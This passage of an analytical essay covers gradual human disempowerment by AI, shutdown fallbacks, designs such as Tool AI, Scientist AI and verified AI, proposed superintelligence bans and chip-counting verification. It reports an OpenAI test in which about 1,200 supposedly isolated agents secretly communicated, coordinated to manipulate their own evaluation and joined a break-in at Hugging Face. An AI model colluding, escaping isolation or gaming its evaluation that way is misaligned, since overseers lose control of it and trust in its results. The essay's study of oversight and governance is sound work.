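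The argument explains well why institutions might come to need people less, but people may keep more influence than it implies. Most pensioners no longer work and so cannot strike, but politicians in many democracies compete for their support because they vote. Votes can therefore protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while other people still run the courts, the civil service and the police.

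### What oil states can show

Kulveit and colleagues' main real-world comparison is with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and need little tax from their citizens. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can use its oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. Several Gulf monarchies fit this description. Many of their citizens are well off but have little say in government, like the people in the milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario.

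Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it remains a democracy. It had a functioning parliament, independent courts and a broad tax system before it found oil, and its citizens could decide what happened to the money. Income that doesn't depend on citizens therefore doesn't inevitably disempower them. Whether they have secure political rights before the money arrives seems to matter a great deal.

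In that respect, established democracies are in a better position than the comparison with Gulf monarchies suggests. But AI could replace people's labour as well as the taxes they pay. Even the richest oil state needs people to staff its ministries, hospitals and army, and those people can refuse to cooperate. Oil states therefore provide no evidence of what would happen if a government needed none of them.

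*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It proposes a surcharge on tokens, the units of text that models process. At a rate of 10%, a company would pay 10 cents on each dollar of use. The money would go to the country where people use the model instead of the one that hosts it.

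This could replace lost revenue, but a state that depended on token taxes would itself be a kind of rentier state. Irwin and colleagues limit the problem by taxing only final consumers, not businesses that use AI to make something else. The government would still have some interest in its citizens having money to spend, but less in whether they earned it or received it from the state.

### Whether people would let it happen

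Gradual disempowerment can run to its end only if the pressures behind it overcome every attempt to stop it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes the problem worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often resisted new technologies or changed how others used them. Jedlička expects social movements, political conflict and differences between countries to slow the process, split it into several paths or reverse it.

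This criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that companies and states would use their growing power to weaken the resistance. But they only explain why resistance might fail and don't show that it would. Unions, churches and politicians from opposing parties have already signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so some organised opposition exists before most of the predicted losses.

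Conflict does not always lead to more human control. The subscribers who sued over the slowdown are also organised citizens defending their interests, and if they win, companies will find it harder to agree on restraint. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause severe social disruption, perhaps before the technology arrives. The critique is a good reason to doubt that human control would decline smoothly and unopposed, but it does not show that a path with more conflict would be safe.

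The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to be as transformative as electricity but to spread through society over decades. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric power, because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between a model's abilities, the useful products built on it, and the adoption of those products, which depends on how fast people and organisations change. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

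They also think people can control AI by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and restricted permissions, without first solving alignment. More and more human work would consist of setting tasks for AI systems and supervising them. Companies that deploy poorly controlled systems would lose money or face regulators, as happened to some developers of driverless cars. In the insurers' game, mistakes would then cost the company responsible more than the £5 million it gains, so competition would reward caution.

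Waymo's gradual expansion from city to city and Utah's limited drug pilots fit this account. Programming fits it less well, since Claude Code's approval prompts went from default to optional in 2026. Adoption seems to be fast where each mistake does little harm and slow where a single mistake can kill. Institutions are at risk because most of their work is of the first kind. A bad draft of a housing grant harms nobody immediately, so little prevents a ministry from handing the drafting of thousands of grants to AI and losing the staff who understood them.

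Slow adoption also gives institutions time to respond, but it doesn't refute an argument about gradual change. The main disagreement is over whether supervision will remain human work. If it does, companies and governments will still need people, and much of Kulveit and colleagues' argument fails. Their argument becomes much stronger if AI systems supervise other AI systems better and more cheaply than people do. So far, people are worse than an automatic checker at spotting dangerous commands, but they still decide which projects to start and which plans to reject.

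### Switching off a system people depend on

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even a large transfer of decisions to AI becomes permanent disempowerment only if people lose every realistic way to restore their control. People may still have effective rights to decide, replacements for the AI system, or institutions able to change the arrangement. Each of these can fail separately, so evidence that people delegate many decisions does not by itself show that they cannot take them back.

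An institution can depend on an AI system so heavily that shutting it down becomes too expensive, even if the system doesn't resist. Hendrycks warned that agents built into power grids and financial systems would be hard to deactivate. Suppose the housing ministry's system also pays rent support to two million households, and each day without payments causes £5 million of harm. With trained staff and up-to-date records, the ministry can resume payments by hand in two days, so an emergency stop costs £10 million. Without them, it needs 90 days and the stop costs £450 million.

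Suppose officials suspect a fault that would do £1 billion of harm if the system keeps running. With the fallback, switching it off is worthwhile if the suspicion has more than a 1% chance of being right, but without the fallback that chance has to be above 45%. The switch works equally well in both cases, but a minister without a fallback has good reason not to use it until the fault is almost as likely as not.

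Fallback capacity looks like waste in years without an emergency, so it is an obvious target for budget cuts. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes constitutional protection for the budgets of institutions that prevent long-term harm, so that only a supermajority could change them. It would also require people to deliberate on high-impact decisions even if AI could decide faster, because institutions that stop deliberating lose the ability to do so. The paper also proposes rules, such as limits on corporate political speech, that would make it harder to turn economic power into political power.

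Sahoo supports these proposals with simulations of a future society, which cannot establish how fast real institutions would decay. But the rent example supports a protected fallback without relying on the simulations. The budget alone would not be enough, because staff who never make payments will forget how. The ministry could handle one district's payments by hand each month to keep staff in practice and find missing records before an emergency. A backup system from another supplier would be cheaper, but it might share the first system's faults.

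Kulveit and colleagues want people to measure the loss of influence as it happens, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend unsupervised. A single institution would learn more from a direct test. The ministry could reject a draft without warning and see whether its staff can produce a sound alternative without the system's help.

### Institutions for AI agents

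Institutions also have to govern agents that work together. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) begins with the OpenAI security test that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up tasks, developed shared conventions and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluation. About 700 of them took part in the break-in. An inspector who examined each agent alone could have missed what they would do together.

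Törnberg proposes seven principles, drawn from research on how people manage shared resources, organisations and science. People should have legitimate authority over goals and acceptable risks and answer to those affected, while agents choose how to do the work. Authority over agents should be open to appeal. The bodies that evaluate work should be separate from those that do it, and evaluators should be independent of one another. The remaining principles cover contributing to shared work, correcting errors and revising the rules.

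Törnberg applies these principles to scientific journals run for AI agents. Agents can produce papers far faster than anyone can check them, so their operators would have to provide good reviews to earn the right to submit. Reviewers would come from different operators, use different families of models where possible, and record their judgements before seeing anyone else's, because agreement between copies of one model is weak evidence that they are right. Törnberg acknowledges that rules designed for people may not work for agents and proposes testing different rules on matched groups of agents.

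Letting agents choose their methods carries the same risk as with the invoice agent. The agents in OpenAI's test had a permitted task but chose an unacceptable way to do it. People therefore also need authority over dangerous methods and enough knowledge to recognise them.

The housing ministry could get some of that knowledge by having a second system, from another supplier, argue against each draft. *Behavioural feasible set* cites work by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole on how competing advocates can limit selective information, because the losing side can appeal. If the criticism helped officials find the best decision in 30% of cases instead of 5%, the average decision would be worth 86 instead of 81, or 58 instead of 43 with the badly aligned version of the drafting system. The gain would be smaller if both systems missed the same problems, so the ministry would still need some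 officials who can judge a file without either system.

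## Safer designs, prohibitions and handing control over

Keeping officials who can judge a file without AI is expensive, and even attentive people overlook many of an AI agent's mistakes. Some researchers therefore want to design AI that needs less supervision, and some lawmakers want to ban systems that nobody could supervise. A few philosophers have asked whether people should still supervise a machine once its judgement is better than theirs.

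### Leaving out one of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that advanced AI is dangerous mainly when it combines autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing mental work well). Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks that a system that matched the best people in all three could replace people altogether and that nobody could control it. He wants developers to build what he calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three.

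A chess program needs no help to play better than any person, but it can only play chess. A chatbot can answer questions on law and medicine, but only when someone asks. The invoice agent pays small bills on its own but does nothing else. In each case, people still have to do something that the system cannot.

Aguirre would enforce the limit mainly through computing power. Developers would have to report how much they use, and governments would cap the amount for both training and running a model. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would also face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from this liability.

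The proposal does not depend on solving alignment. A perfectly obedient AI could still concentrate power in the few companies that own it, and Aguirre wants to prevent that too. He also expects tools to deliver most of what people want from AI, including medical and scientific advances.

But the three properties are matters of degree, and customers pay for all of them. When Aguirre wrote in March 2025, autonomy lagged behind the other two. Since then companies have made it their main selling point, and a personal agent such as a Dot is already general and works while its owner is away. A rule against such products would now take them away from people who already use them.

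### An AI that answers but does not act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" without autonomy, which would explain the world but have no goals to pursue in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. Researchers could use it to speed up their work, and developers could use it as a guardrail on agents that other people build despite the risks.

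The Scientist AI might act as a guardrail when, for example, the invoice agent receives an email with new bank details for a supplier and proposes to update the record. Suppose the Scientist AI gives a probability of 0.9 to the theory that the supplier has changed banks, and 0.1 to the theory that a thief wrote the email. A system that acted on the more likely theory would make the update. The Scientist AI instead reports a 10% chance of fraud, and if the company has set a limit of 1%, the software blocks the update. The guardrail does not have the goal of finishing the task, so it has less incentive than the agent to understate the risk.

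Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The 2025 paper is a research plan for a building block and does not describe a finished system.

The standard objection is that tools are easily turned into agents. A short program can prompt a question-answering model for the command that would best achieve some goal, run the command, feed the result back and repeat. The model and the program together then act as an agent, even though the model itself is unchanged. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen added the economic argument that agents will outcompete tools because they save people's time and can also choose what to learn next. The rapid spread of agents since then supports his prediction.

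Non-agentic AI is still useful as a guardrail, even in a world full of agents, but a safe model needs rules about what people may connect it to. If the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the model), anyone can add the loop that turns it into an agent, and nobody can enforce those rules.

### Proofs about the world

A third design aims for guarantees instead of probabilities alone. Dalrymple and colleagues, whose co-authors include Bengio and Stuart Russell, set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

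- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

For the invoice agent, the world model would describe how the bank processes payments and how often suppliers' emails are forged. The specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance per day of losing more than £1,000. The verifier would allow an action only with a proof that it stays within that limit. As with proof-carrying code, the proof can cover the action alone. Undecidability results do not rule this out, because the verifier can reject any action that it cannot prove meets the specification.

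Proofs of this kind used to take a huge amount of work. In 2009 Klein and colleagues reported that verifying seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines, had taken roughly 20 person-years. In 2026, AI systems began to produce difficult proofs that a machine can check. For example, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with a proof in Lean. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from a small set of logical rules. A person who trusts Lean does not have to understand the proof or trust the AI that wrote it.

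The same ability should make it much cheaper to verify ordinary software. A company could ask an AI to prove that its payment program never sends more than £500 without a second signature, whatever instructions an AI agent gives it. Such a proof covers every possible input, including any that a hostile agent might look for.

People still have to decide what to prove. The hypothesis that OpenAI's model refuted takes a few lines to state, and experts agree on what it means. Nobody has a comparable statement of "this payment is not fraudulent". The payment program can follow its proven rule and still send £400 to a thief, because the rule refers to amounts and signatures, while fraud depends on who wrote the invoice and why.

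A short calculation shows how much depends on the world model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a serious loss to one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The most that the company can conclude is that the chance of a loss is below

0.000001 + 0.01 ≈ 1%.

Making the proof a thousand times stronger would barely change the total. Only better evidence about banks, suppliers and thieves would change it much. Andrew Dickson raised a related objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that proofs are about symbols and that no one has detailed enough models of people and societies to connect those symbols to harm. As a partial answer, Dalrymple and colleagues propose building uncertainty into the model, watching for signs that the world no longer matches it, and switching to a safe fallback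 when that happens.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to a programme that Dalrymple designed around this approach. The approach is best suited to areas such as balancing an electricity grid, where engineers already have good equations. For a general assistant that reads emails from strangers, writing the specification is a much bigger obstacle than proving that the system meets it.

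### A bill to ban superintelligence

If none of these designs is ready for the most powerful systems, developers could decline to build those systems. The Pro-Human AI Declaration called for a conditional prohibition, and in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a permanent one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that British legislators have a bill with the same aim.

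The American bill classes a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). An earlier version, in Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, was stricter and included systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks.

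Both tests are hard to apply. Whether a model beats people at "most" tasks depends on who chooses the tasks. Leading models now solve famous mathematical problems but failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. No one can safely run a full test of whether a system could disempower humanity.

The bill would also pause work on any system whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors' summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

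Sanders argues that if the industry's own leaders admit they are losing control, letting them make their products more advanced is irresponsible. Some of their employees agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games", as quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti wants governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

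The most contested part of the bill covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. The bill lists six "precursor" traits, defined as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) adds the ability to hack into computers and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits.

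Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this would outlaw AI already in use. When they announced the bill, its own sponsors said that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and it would not pause simple ones. But the ban on precursors appears to cover any leading model that can deceive people, and if it does, the temporary pause and the charters would make little difference to such a model.

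Supporters might reply that the bill is meant to cover existing models, since OpenAI rated one of its own products Critical for cyber risk. But the bill could also cover systems that supporters would want to keep. Bengio and his co-authors hope that a Scientist AI will accelerate science, including research on AI safety. If it also greatly accelerated AI research in general, it would have a trait the bill forbids, even though its designers had left out the autonomy that makes such a system dangerous.

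### A narrower ban on self-improving AI

Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, which in turn designs still better AI. In November he called it a priority for the next Congress and thought it might attract Republicans. In September, Representative Ro Khanna had planned a temporary ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

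Self-improvement is worth singling out because it could outpace safety testing. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* points out that only thousands of people do frontier AI research today, whereas automation could add the equivalent of millions because developers can run many copies of an AI system in parallel. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its research.

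A law would still have to define where ordinary assistance ends. An AI that fixes a bug in training software improves AI a little, and an AI that designs and trains its successor on its own clearly does what Casar fears. Anthropic's 26% falls between the two. Reason notes that the broader bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. A limit on how much research AI may do without a person's approval would be easier to apply, although developers hold the records needed to check whether they complied.

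### Checking a ban by counting chips

A ban works only if people can detect violations, and a training run leaves few traces outside the building where it happens. But it needs a great many specialised chips, which only a handful of companies make. Aguirre would therefore have manufacturers report whom they sell to, have inspectors compare those sales with the chips in registered data centres, and use security features in the chips to help enforce the limits.

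Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it is training. The owner would later give inspectors a record of the whole run, and they would repeat short stretches of it to check whether the fingerprints match. If a developer had trained a larger model than it declared, some fingerprints would not match its record.

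The amount of hardware involved determines how well this works. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁵ operations that lasts 30 days then needs about 9,650 chips. If inspectors check one chip in every thousand at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the n chips in a secret run is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

This is almost certain for 9,650 chips. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. The table assumes that the amount needed falls by two-thirds every year.

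| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Chips for a 30-day run | Chance that inspectors pick one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 9,650 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3,220 | 96% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 1,070 | 66% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 360 | 30% |

By then the run would also be far below the legal limit of 10²⁵. A government could keep lowering the limit and checking more chips, but it would gradually have to inspect universities and ordinary companies as well. Inspectors would miss any chips that never entered the register, including any that a country makes for itself.

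Self-improvement is even harder to police this way. Chips used to answer customers' questions during the day can run AI researchers at night, so counting chips reveals little about whether a company is automating its research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a feedback loop in which AI improves the software behind AI and so speeds up its own development. They discuss two things that might slow the loop down. Finding better algorithms may require ever more computing power, and training each new system takes time. A cap on chips would still restrain self-improvement if the need for computing power slows the loop a lot, but if it slows it only a little, a company could make dangerous progress while staying within the cap.

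Much of the technology needed to verify agreements on AI does not exist yet. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a RAND strategy for keeping America's options open, which includes building technology to verify possible agreements. Better verification might also win support from some of the people a ban would restrain. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), Demis Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused, and Dario Amodei favoured trying to slow down if other countries did the same.

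### What a ban would cost

Opponents most often warn that a country that stops alone will lose to one that does not. President Trump told the United Nations in September that whoever wins the race for superintelligence "wins". Some in the technology industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill requires the government to seek such agreements, but the American pause would not depend on them.

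In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, opposes the bill even though he worries about AI. He wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, even one of several years, may be necessary, but he rejects a permanent ban by one country. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but asked for a more measured approach. Reason also objects that people could go to prison for reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which matters more when the definitions are vague.

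Delay has a price too, because advanced AI might cure diseases sooner. Suppose it would bring equal benefits every year for a century, but there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe at the start that destroys them all. Going ahead is then worth 90 years of benefits on average. A pause of five years leaves at most 95, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk to q, where

95 × (1 − q) > 90,

or q is below about 5.3%. The pause has to cut the risk nearly in half, which is unlikely if developers just wait. If the benefits would last for a thousand years, cutting the risk from 10% to 9.5% is enough. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what people would achieve during a pause and how much weight they give to later generations. Patients who need a cure within five years have good reason to answer differently from people who are thinking about the next century.

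A permanent ban gives up far more, but in a democracy the legislature can repeal it. The best argument for prohibition is that people who hold off on building a superintelligence can still build it later, but if they build one that takes control, they may never get another choice. This argument is weaker for a country acting alone, which may be unable to undo what a rival builds in the meantime.

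### Decisions that people cannot take back

Some people see the human veto itself as a danger. Price and Vold, two Cambridge philosophers, point out that people do many terrible things to one another and to other creatures. A powerful machine that faithfully served human wishes would amplify this behaviour. They argue that people should, for safety's sake, want machines to be ethically as well as intellectually superhuman. Such machines might guide people to a much better world.

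They see two problems. The "getting started" problem is that people have to tell the machines what to look for, but they are confused about their own ideals and disagree with one another. The "destination" problem is that people who defer to moral guides may give up their autonomy. For example, an AI might allocate a health service's money more fairly and efficiently than doctors can, but senior doctors would lose some of their discretion.

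Losing a freedom can be progress, as when societies took away the freedom to keep slaves. But Price and Vold ask whether people want to live in "a well-curated moral zoo", where the fences are so well made that nobody notices them. Contentment there would be poor evidence that people were still in charge. Price and Vold do not recommend this future. They conclude that giving machines general intelligence will require giving them moral authority, and that people should think about where this leads before they start.

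Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, offered one answer to the getting-started problem in 2004. His paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* proposed an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. It would follow those considered wishes, unlike Yampolskiy's car, which takes its passenger to the gym without being asked. Yudkowsky now campaigns for an international halt to developing superintelligence because he does not believe anyone knows how to give a machine the right aims.

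The case for handing control to AI is stronger when the alternative is control by a few people. Whoever can switch off or redirect a powerful AI can also misuse it, and a dictator's ability to switch it off does little to protect everyone else. A system that nobody could redirect might protect citizens from a coup, but it would also prevent them from correcting its mistakes.

Suppose a health service expects an AI to produce 100 units of benefit a year for 20 years, and its doctors to produce 80. There is a 10% chance that the AI's judgement is badly wrong and that it produces nothing.

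| Arrangement | Expected benefit over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Doctors decide | 1,600 |
| The AI decides and nobody can replace it | 1,800 |
| The AI decides, and people notice bad judgement after a year and replace it | 1,952 |

Irrevocable delegation does better than the doctors, but revocable delegation does better still, unless people are too quick to interfere. Replacing a good AI at the outset loses 400 units, so if people do this with probability w, the expected benefit falls to 1,952 − 360w. Giving up the right to replace the AI is better only if w is above about 0.42. If an AI with bad judgement would cause a catastrophe instead of producing nothing, people would have to replace good AIs even more often to justify giving up that right.

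The calculation assumes that they notice the bad judgement and that they still have staff who can take over, unlike the housing ministry without a fallback. If either assumption is false, the last two arrangements produce the same result.

A good outcome that people cannot revoke would not be pro-human by the Declaration's standard, because people must be able to override AI systems as well as choose what to delegate. This would be true even if the outcome were safe and generous and the people living under it had voted for it. Constitutions also bind later generations, often for good reasons, but people interpret them and can amend them, if only by a large majority. Citizens born after an irrevocable transfer of control would have no comparable way to change it. A rule that let people take decisions back only after a long delay and a broad vote would limit rash interference and could still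 count as pro-human.

Aguirre would accept more independent systems, but only after people had learned how to build and govern them safely, and only if humanity as a whole deliberately chose to build them. No institution today can make that decision on humanity's behalf.
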